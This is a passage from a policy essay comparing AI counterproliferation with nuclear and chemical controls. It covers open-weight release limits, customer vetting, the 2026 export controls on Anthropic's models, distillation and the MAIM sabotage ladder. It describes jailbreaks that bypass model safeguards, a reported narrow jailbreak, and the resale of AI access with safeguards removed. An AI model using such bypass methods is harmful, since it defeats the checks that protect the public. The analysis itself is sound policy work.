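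The article also proposes extending legal obligations to companies that host open models, which would recover some of the lost control. The servers needed to run a large open model are expensive, so many users rent access from a hosting company, which could watch for misuse as the original developer would. OpenAI similarly wants governments to require hosting companies to secure the systems they control, though it would benefit from a rule that burdened companies offering cheaper open models. Neither proposal would reach groups that have their own servers or are satisfied with a smaller model.

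### Choosing a limit on release

Governments have four main choices, and they can use different ones for different capabilities.

| Choice | What happens | Closest older practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | The developer decides | Ordinary scientific publishing | One careless developer is enough |
| Testing before release | Someone measures dangerous abilities before the developer publishes | Review of dangerous biological papers | Users can add abilities after the test |
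| Staged release | The developer hosts the model first and publishes the weights later | Telling a software maker about a flaw before announcing it | The delay may be too short to help |
| Ban above a capability threshold | Nobody may publish a model that crosses it | Legal secrecy for nuclear weapon designs | It does not bind foreign developers |

#### Nuclear secrecy

The United States comes close to banning the publication of nuclear weapon designs. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about designing or making these weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person works it out alone. In March 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case in September after a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter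 containing similar information. A legal ban on publishing model weights would also fail if anyone outside its reach published something equivalent.

Nuclear controls could survive a failure to keep bomb designs secret because a design is only part of a bomb. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years but had no plutonium to build it. Someone who downloads a model capable of cyberattacks needs no equivalent material, so a failed ban on the spread of weights would be much more serious.

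#### Dangerous biological findings

Biologists have more experience with case-by-case review. In 2011 two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that the journals leave out important details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers, it supported publication, and both appeared that year. The Dutch government required the Rotterdam team to obtain an export licence before sending its paper to the journal. By contrast, the short-lived US control on model weights exempted published weights.

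The review came after the researchers had done the work and presented some of it at a conference. The US government later began to assess some experiments of this kind before funding them. AI developers could likewise decide before training whether to publish a model, and leave specialised biological data out of its training if they plan to. A review just before release puts much more pressure on the reviewer to approve the model, because the developer has already spent money on training it.

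#### What fits which capability

The US government currently prefers voluntary testing. Under the executive order of June 2026, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. The order focuses on cyber abilities, and National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* notes that it expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or distributing models. A developer that wants to publish dangerous weights can therefore decline to take part.

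Staged release makes most sense for cyber abilities, because defenders can use the delay to repair their software. On the day of the order, Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 200. It kept the weights, so it could still have reversed the decision. Meta staged its release of LLaMA by sending the weights to selected users, and they leaked. An open developer could instead host its model for six months, let defenders use it to find flaws, and publish the weights only after they have repaired the most serious ones. Some flaws will remain for years, especially in industrial equipment, so waiting for every repair would amount to a ban on open release.

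Delaying the open release of model weights helps much less against biological weapons than against cyberattacks. Software makers can release a patch within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer, and nobody can prepare one for every pathogen that a model might help someone make. So few people legitimately need help making pathogens that banning the open release of models above a high threshold of this capability would do society little harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an international ban, because a national one would leave the strongest Chinese models available to everyone.

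Pan and Cheng suggest a tax on developers that rises with a model's tested potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tax would give developers a reason to remove dangerous abilities or restrict access, without banning publication. But setting it requires pricing a risk that nobody can measure well, and a state-backed developer might just pay. Their more promising idea is to reward responsible developers with easier trade in chips and to impose export controls on those that fail to take precautions. Chinese companies that publish their best models still want American chips, so this offer might influence them where an American publication ban could not.

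## Controlling who can use a hosted model

Nuclear suppliers sometimes try to keep control of what they sell. When Russia agreed to fuel Iran's reactor at Bushehr, it required Iran to send back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium. But the fuel stays in Iran for years first, and inspectors have to watch it all that time. The provider of a hosted AI model gives customers only the model's answers. It can read a request before answering it, refuse it, limit how many requests a customer sends, or close the account. That is more control than a uranium seller has over a customer, but it helps only if the provider can tell which customers to worry about.

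### Checking the customer

A provider can ask a new customer for just an email address and a payment card, or it can require a government identity document, company records and an explanation of the work. It can also check who owns the customer. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused companies with majority owners in China, wherever the companies themselves are based. Stricter checks drive away some honest customers, and a determined actor can still get in through a front company, a reseller or a stolen account.

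Chemical suppliers have made similar checks for decades. Before members of the Chemical Weapons Convention export Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member, they must get a certificate from the receiving government. In it, the government states the end user, the quantity and the purpose, and promises that nobody will pass the chemicals on. The US Commerce Department also gives exporters a list of "red flags", such as a buyer whose business has no use for the product, or one who offers to pay cash for a very expensive item.

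These checks work only if the seller wants to know the answer, and they mostly end when the goods leave. In the 1980s the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes in 2005, some 17 years after Iraq's gas attacks on the Kurds. An AI provider usually knows less than a chemical company when it accepts a customer, because there is no factory to visit and no delivery address, but it learns far more afterwards. If an account registered to a dental practice starts asking for code to break into power companies, the provider can see the mismatch and block the next answer.

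### Watching the use

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they also use classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that block requests and answers that look dangerous. Users try to get around both safeguards with jailbreaks, which are ways of wording or arranging a request so that the model answers anyway. Some jailbreaks are narrow and extract only one kind of answer, while universal jailbreaks give access to a wide range of forbidden abilities.

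Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains how the company applied this to Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. Company staff, US and British government testers and private firms spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very hard to produce, keep other jailbreaks narrow, and use monitoring to catch any that succeeded. It also admitted that many users found the safeguards too broad.

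Overblocking is hard to avoid because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that a provider receives 100 million requests a day, that 100 of them are seriously harmful, and that its classifier catches 95 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest:

share of flagged requests that are harmful = (100 × 0.95) ÷ (100 × 0.95 + 99,999,900 × 0.001) ≈ 0.1 percent

The classifier would flag about 100,000 requests a day, of which 95 would be harmful. The provider can block them all automatically, which would frustrate many users, but its staff cannot investigate them all. Looking for patterns works better, since an account that triggers the classifier 50 times in a week is much more suspicious than 50 accounts that trigger it once each.

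Providers have to keep records to look for patterns. Anthropic required that customer data for Fable 5 be kept for 30 days, and said that this hurt its relations with customers. Many companies do not want a supplier to store their source code or legal documents. Thirty days may also be too short to reveal an operation spread over several months.

Closing an account ends the use of its stored work and connections, and gives the provider something to share with the police and other providers. The person behind the account can still try again, and may lose little from the closure if they work like the attackers who ran their operations on keys stolen from other companies.

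### Vetted access

Where attackers and defenders need the same ability, a provider can restrict it to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Instead of releasing it publicly, Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Some accounts also call this model Mythos 5, which is the name of a separate release that followed in June.

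OpenAI's Daybreak programme relies more than Glasswing on varying the model's safeguards by user. The public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI plans to apply looser limits to defenders it has approved. Glasswing began by giving a short list of organisations a model nobody else could use. A tiered system can reach many more people, including security researchers who work alone, but the provider has to check thousands of applicants it has never dealt with.

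The size of the group matters because any member can lose control of its access. If each organisation has a 1 percent chance of this in a year, and the chances are independent,

chance of at least one loss = 1 − 0.99^(number of organisations)

If each organisation with access has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 percent with 50 organisations and 87 percent with 200, roughly the numbers before and after Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June. The 1 percent figure is illustrative, and large banks probably protect their accounts better than small suppliers do. Leaked access also does less damage than stolen weights, because the provider can cut off the account once it notices.

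If only a small group can use a model, attackers will look for the hospitals and water companies that were left out. The executive order of June 2026 was meant to address this by having the Department of Homeland Security help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to set up a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials.

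The framework was to give the government 30-day early access to a model. It was also to let a developer ask whether a model under development is covered, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that receive it after the government. The order creates no mandatory licence, so officials could not use it to stop a release.

Choosing the partners may be the more important power. A chosen company gets weeks or months to repair its software before its competitors can. As Mondaq points out, the order sets no criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that officials could use such arrangements against companies they are in conflict with. Officials were already in conflict with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labelled a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the armed forces could use its models. Anthropic was challenging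 the label in court.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It was built on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which was for selected users, but had safeguards for public use. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

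The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that day. According to a later account from Mondaq, it had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The two sides described the danger very differently. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis based on public reporting, a US company told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and reach the model's full cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic said the government gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its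 flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

If Anthropic was right, the directive denied attackers almost nothing, because they could do the same work with another model. A brief shutdown was easier to defend if officials knew of a more serious bypass, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did without the government's evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A formal review might at least have tested the claim before hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product.

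Nationality was also a poor guide to which users were dangerous. The rule shut out a security team at a Canadian hospital but would have let an American criminal keep using the model. To apply it properly, Anthropic would have had to learn every user's citizenship, and it soon changed its privacy policy to say it may collect this information. Even then, the rule would not have stopped a foreign intelligence officer using an American's account.

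On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as saying that talks with the company had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic could now give Mythos 5, without a licence, to government-accepted organisations named in an annex. The company said these were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5, the less powerful model, stayed under control.

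Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, ending the controls after 18 days. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Public access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. It is hard to tell from the letters whether those commitments made the models much safer or the government decided that it had overestimated the danger.

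OpenAI faced a milder version of this, with no published licence requirement. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad release.

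The episode shows how quickly a government can stop the use of a hosted model. Anthropic disabled two models worldwide on the day the letter arrived, whereas inspectors needed months to remove Syria's declared chemicals. Anthropic could do this only because it had kept the weights. Mistakes are also more harmful, since a wrong decision takes effect just as quickly. Foreign customers may conclude that they should not depend on an American model for anything essential.

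### Whether access is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS can do this without first publishing a rule or listing the item. Members of the Australia Group have similar "catch-all" controls, under which a government can require a licence for an unlisted chemical if it tells the exporter that the buyer may want it for a weapon. "Is informed" letters suit AI because a new ability can appear within weeks, but other developers can't tell from one company's letter what would lead BIS to send them one.

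The letter of 12 June relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second provision is an odd basis for excluding all foreigners. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities made some risk from foreign military intelligence plausible, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that ground.

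Lutnick also relied on the deemed export rule. If an engineer in California shows controlled technology to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law can treat this as an export to India, even if the technology never leaves the United States. The rule applies to the "release" of technology or source code, and the dispute is about whether a model is released when it answers a question.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that this reading is "a considerable stretch". A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets text back, but doesn't see the weights, architecture or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that the ability to access technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Three earlier BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, also did not treat using software over a network as an export.

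The government's best argument is probably distillation. If a user can copy part of a model's ability by collecting its answers, access might amount to a slow release of the model. The essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program that a computer runs, but the rules exclude the finished program from deemed exports. If laborious reconstruction does not count for ordinary software, it is hard to see why it should count for AI. The comparison is persuasive about the present rules, although Congress could decide that copying an AI model is dangerous enough to treat differently.

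Treating the model itself as controlled technology is also difficult because the law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify that item in his letter. As a more orderly alternative, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish its technical concerns and place the models in a temporary category for newly controlled items. Developers would then know what to avoid, and officials would have to explain the limit they chose.

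Legion LegalTech, an American company that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued that Lutnick had exceeded his legal powers and that the model and its answers are informational materials, which US sanctions law protects from some restrictions. The controls ended a week later, leaving little for a court to stop, so the court may never rule on whether access is an export. Until a court or Congress decides that question, BIS can threaten another developer with the same theory, and the developer would have to weigh a long lawsuit against a few weeks of lost sales.

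### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The order required secrecy only for the benchmark and the process around it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Some details of the framework came from people who had seen it or heard about it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, excludes open ones, and, according to these sources, does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) adds that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but much of the industry still did not know which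 models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A smaller developer could therefore spend months on a model without knowing whether officials would want to see it first.

Leaving open models out of pre-release reviews is a serious weakness for counterproliferation. These reviews matter more for open models than for closed ones because nobody can recall published weights. The government can reasonably examine closed models first for the first few months because they are the most capable, but open models have been reaching similar scores within about half a year.

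The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed uncertainties about which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies such as Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests models before release. If American rules delayed that access, a British bank could be attacked using AI capabilities that the British government had not been allowed to examine.

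By the end of that month, the White House had added a voluntary accord with leading companies and a Super Intelligence Task Force, which was considering how existing liability laws apply to AI developers, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 4 November, Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, promised to set out "in the next week or two" all the laws that apply to AI laboratories, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A list of existing laws would help companies, but they could not learn from it how the NSA chooses the models it reviews.

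Conner had already argued, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the scheme is voluntary "in name only". He thinks that no single step amounts to licensing, but that developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and will do as officials ask. OpenAI's limited preview two weeks after the directive is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI had its own reasons to want good relations with the government and to be careful with a model that could help hackers.

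The Center is a left-leaning research group and a frequent critic of the administration, but some of its concern would apply to an administration of either party. Officials who secretly choose trusted partners could favour political allies or competitors in which they have a financial interest. The article accepts that a president may need power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but argues that Congress should require disclosure and court review. In its statement objecting to the directive, Anthropic similarly said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who can check how the government uses this power.

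### Copying a model by using it

Access control has to deal with customers who want the model's abilities more than its answers. In distillation, the developer of the new model adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −(sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the new model gives to each token of the original's answers)

The loss falls as the new model becomes more likely to write what the original wrote. A company that distils its own model can get more from each answer, because it can see the probability the original gave to every possible next token. An outside customer usually sees only the tokens the original produced, so the new model learns less from each answer and the customer needs more of them.

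In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The last column of the table shows the rough scale, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Abilities it seemed to want | Approximate amount of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, and grading answers | 0.3 billion tokens |
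| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Programming and the use of software tools | 7 billion tokens |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming by AI agents | 26 billion tokens |

The totals come to only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might send in a month. A limit on requests would therefore inconvenience real customers before it stopped the campaign. Providers have to look instead for many accounts that behave alike, which again requires them to keep records and compare customers.

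The US government later made the same accusation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "industrial-scale" campaigns with tens of thousands of accounts. China's embassy in Washington rejected the charge. In 2025 DeepSeek had responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI by saying that its R1 model had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models. But it acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained text written by those models, so R1 could have picked up some of their knowledge indirectly.

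Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with these companies and supports tighter controls on their chips. It linked the accounts to the companies through network addresses and other technical signs, but outsiders cannot check this without the underlying records. Its figures are therefore better evidence that somebody was collecting answers on a large scale than of who benefited.

How much ability these answers transferred is even less certain. On the assumption above, the three campaigns total about 33 billion tokens, or 0.33 percent of the text in a 10-trillion-token training run. DeepSeek's share is tiny. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested this kind of copying in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using smaller models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the copies were about as good as the original, but closer tests showed that they had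 mostly picked up its confident style and improved little on tasks the copied answers did not cover.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can work with little data when the model being trained already has most of the knowledge it needs. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues markedly improved an existing Chinese model's performance in competition mathematics by training it on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. A strong model may need only examples of how to use its knowledge, but a weak one cannot get the missing knowledge from those examples. Distillation therefore probably helps a leading Chinese laboratory far more than it would a terrorist cell.

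Kratsios conceded that distilled models do not perform as well as the originals, though they can look similar on selected tests at much lower cost. The danger is that a company could use distillation to close part of the gap quickly, then publish the weights without comparable safeguards. A criminal who could never have run a distillation campaign could then download the model for free. Since the company still needs chips for its own training, limits on chips and limits on access support each other.

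### Whether a model's answers are controlled technology

The government could also regulate individual answers rather than the model. The US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict technical data about weapons, and separate US rules restrict technology for dual-use goods. Both cover information because of what it allows someone to build. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that a missile guidance design is therefore controlled whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it.

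The article describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with a former specialist in these rules. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled weapons data in at least one category. The testers did not check the answers by building anything, and they kept the categories secret. The tests show that models can produce restricted kinds of text, but not how useful that text would be to someone building a weapon.

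Both sets of rules exempt published information, so developers can argue that their models' answers are exempt because the models learned from public documents. But a model may combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and a private answer to one user is not a publication. The weapons rules also recognise only certain ways of making information public. Even so, many answers will repeat published information, and a lawyer would have to compare each answer with everything in print to be sure whether it does.

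The article treats the company that runs a closed model as the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what the model will refuse. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on intent, so a company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model. The Yemeni cell, for example, used Claude for rocket and missile software. If any of that code met the legal definition, this reasoning could make Anthropic liable for an export that it discovered and reported itself. Punishing every such case could discourage companies from looking for misuse or disclosing it.

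Full compliance also seems impossible. Deciding whether one document is controlled can take an expert hours, and the answer depends on the recipient's citizenship and location. A design that a Canadian in Canada may receive without a licence could be illegal to send to a Russian in Russia. A model has to respond within seconds to someone whose identity it cannot verify. If a developer blocked everything that might be controlled, its model would lose much of its value in aerospace, electronics and manufacturing, while a Chinese competitor could keep answering such questions.

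Just Security proposes concentrating on the most dangerous subjects and expecting less of developers on others. Officials would also consider whether foreign models already give the same answers. Inside a company, staff may use more capable models with fewer safeguards. The existing practice of universities and defence contractors fits better there. They log use, control access to sensitive systems and train employees in the rules.

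That approach would make the export question manageable for a provider. The provider could refuse detailed help with missile guidance to unknown users, allow it for a defence contractor whose staff it has checked, and keep records of both. Legal protection for providers that report their own failures would make those records more useful. None of this would work for a downloaded open-weight model, which has no provider to check users.

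## Disrupting acquisition and defending against what has spread

When denial fails, counterproliferation in the narrow sense means noticing that an actor of concern is acquiring a capability, deciding whether to interrupt the acquisition, and protecting the likely targets. With AI, noticing can be fairly easy if the actor is training a large model, but almost impossible if it is running a copy of someone else's.

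### What gives a programme away

Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium takes large plants or releases detectable traces, but a small laboratory can assemble the finished weapon. Herzog and co-author David Allison explain that monitors have therefore concentrated on the production of fissile material.

Chemical programmes are easier to confuse with other activity. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, partly because a soil sample from nearby reportedly contained an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. The factory made medicines, and the US government never published convincing evidence that it had also made chemical weapons or their ingredients. Soil evidence proved correct in Japan, where police found residues of sarin production near Aum Shinrikyo's compound in late 1994, but they did not raid it until after the attack on the Tokyo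 subway the following March.

Like a nuclear reactor, a large training run is harder to hide than chemical weapons production in a pesticide plant. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days draws about 45 megawatts, so the site needs a substation and rows of cooling equipment, both visible in satellite images. The site's power use may also show what kind of work the chips are doing. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, tens of thousands of chips paused and restarted together, and the site's demand jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. An electricity company could guess from this pattern that its customer was training a model, but not what the model was for.

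The location of such a site is also hard to keep secret. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of Stargate UAE, a data centre complex under construction near Abu Dhabi. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which was not publicly known, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

| Sign | Nuclear weapons programme | Chemical weapons programme | Training a leading AI model | Running a downloaded model |
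|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Reactor, enrichment plant or extraction plant | A factory that may look like any other | Data centre with its own substation | An office or a flat |
| Purchases | Special metals, centrifuge parts | Precursors, corrosion-resistant equipment | Tens of thousands of chips | One or two servers, or none |
| Physical traces | Particles and gases | Residues in soil and waste water | Heat and swings in power demand | About 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server |
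| Other people's records | Suppliers, customs | Suppliers, customs | Chip sellers, electricity company, cloud provider | Perhaps a record of the download |
| Hardest to see | Assembly of the weapon | Purpose of the plant | Purpose of the model | Nearly everything before the attack |

The provider of a hosted model is best placed to detect misuse because it can read the requests. Once someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the remaining signs come from what the person does with it. A hacker still has to probe a network, and a would-be poisoner has to buy chemicals. Police and intelligence agencies already look for such activity, and watching for it would work better than searching for the model, although in cyber operations the first visible activity may be the attack itself.

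Detection of AI programmes will probably get harder. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, the 45-megawatt site shrinks to 15 megawatts after one year and to 1.7 megawatts after three, about as much as a medium-sized factory uses. Allison and Herzog describe a similar contest over nuclear secrecy with a simple index:

relative advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect

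The model starts at 20 − 50 = −30, which means that the detectors are ahead. The numbers are illustrative, and how the two terms change is more interesting. Commercial technology steadily makes hiding easier, while governments tend to improve detection in bursts after something has gone wrong, as when the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme led to the Additional Protocol. If governments wait for a similar shock before they build ways to monitor AI programmes, the sites they need to find may be much smaller by then.

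### Stopping a shipment

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded the *So San*, a ship carrying North Korean Scud missiles to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law forbade the sale. Partly in response, President Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. More than 100 countries have since endorsed the PSI, which has no treaty, headquarters or budget. Members promise to use their existing laws to search suspicious ships and aircraft on their own territory, and to consider letting others board ships that fly their flag. The United States also made agreements with Liberia, Panama and other countries with large merchant fleets. Under some of these, American forces may board a ship if its flag state does not answer a request within two hours.

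The best-known seizure took place that October. American and British intelligence had learned that the German-owned *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The parts had come through Dubai from a Malaysian factory working for A. Q. Khan's network. At the German government's request, the owner sent the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

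American officials presented the seizure as a success for the new initiative, but former officials later told *Arms Control Today* that it grew out of a separate, older operation against Khan. Intelligence agencies had been following his network for years, so the seizure mostly gave them proof they could use in public. Libya had also been in secret talks with London and Washington since March. A government that wanted to copy the *BBC China* operation for AI would therefore need years of intelligence work on smugglers as well as permission to board ships.

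Chip shipments are at least bulky enough to intercept in transit. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers holding the 32,000 chips for the 90-day run would weigh about 520 tonnes. But smugglers can divide them into hundreds of air shipments that look like ordinary trade. Also, the PSI covers only weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials, so its members would have to widen it or make a new agreement for chips.

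Model weights can be sent electronically, without a ship to carry them. Khan's network posed a similar problem. Swiss investigators found digital drawings of nuclear weapons on computers belonging to engineers who had worked for him. The Swiss government announced in 2008 that it had destroyed the files, but nobody could establish who else had copies.

Against small actors, court action may be more useful than naval interdiction. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group that used stolen customer keys to sell access to Microsoft's AI services with the model safeguards bypassed, and a court let the company seize a website central to the business. This approach works when criminals depend on a service that a court can reach. If a group runs a downloaded model on its own server, police would have to find its members instead.

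### Sabotage and air strikes

Governments have more often used sabotage and force against nuclear programmes than against chemical ones, and the results vary a great deal.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad before it began operating. France had supplied the reactor, and the IAEA was inspecting it. Specialists still disagree about how much plutonium Iraq could have made there unnoticed. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who used Iraqi sources for *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concluded that Iraq had only been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid. The raid closed one route to a bomb but probably made Iraq more determined to build one. Afterwards Saddam Hussein put far more people and money into an effort based on enriched uranium, which he hid from inspectors.

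Israel had a better result in Syria. On 6 September 2007 it destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that the IAEA later judged was "very likely" a nuclear reactor. North Korea had helped to build it. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and its silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad to deny any loss and avoid retaliating. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. It had only one such site, little nuclear industry and a single foreign supplier, so it could not easily start again.

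Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time. Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from a few months to about two years, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. The worm also spread to tens of thousands of other computers, and specialists published detailed analyses of how it worked. A government that attacks with software may therefore teach others the technique.

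Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but outsiders have had little evidence since then on which to judge. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA had been carrying out near-daily inspections before the attacks. In November 2026 it still could not say where Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, or in what condition. At 60 percent enrichment, that stock contains

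440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kilograms of uranium-235

This is more than ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, adds that the agency cannot confirm the plant's exact location.

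The strikes also made Iran less willing to let inspectors return. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, Iran's deputy foreign minister said that the agency probably wanted to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping inspectors out, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because a visit would reveal what the bombs had missed. The attacks destroyed equipment and probably delayed a bomb, but nobody outside Iran can now find the stock that inspectors could measure before.

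These cases suggest that an attack delays a programme longest when the programme has one vital site and no means of replacing it. A terrorist group with a downloaded model has no such site, while a major power training AI models has several, along with the engineers and money to build more.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* nevertheless gives sabotage a central role between major powers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang assume that a major power would disable a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain permanent dominance through AI or lose control of an AI that endangers everyone. If each side expects this, neither should try for dominance. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argues that the AI superpowers are already in this position.

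The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder, so that each side can recognise what the other is doing. The last column of the table is a judgement about how the victim would see each step.

| Step | Actions | Would the victim know? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings | Perhaps never |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often | It might blame a software fault |
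| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant | Yes, though perhaps not who did it |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant | Yes |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, or threatening targets unrelated to AI | Yes |

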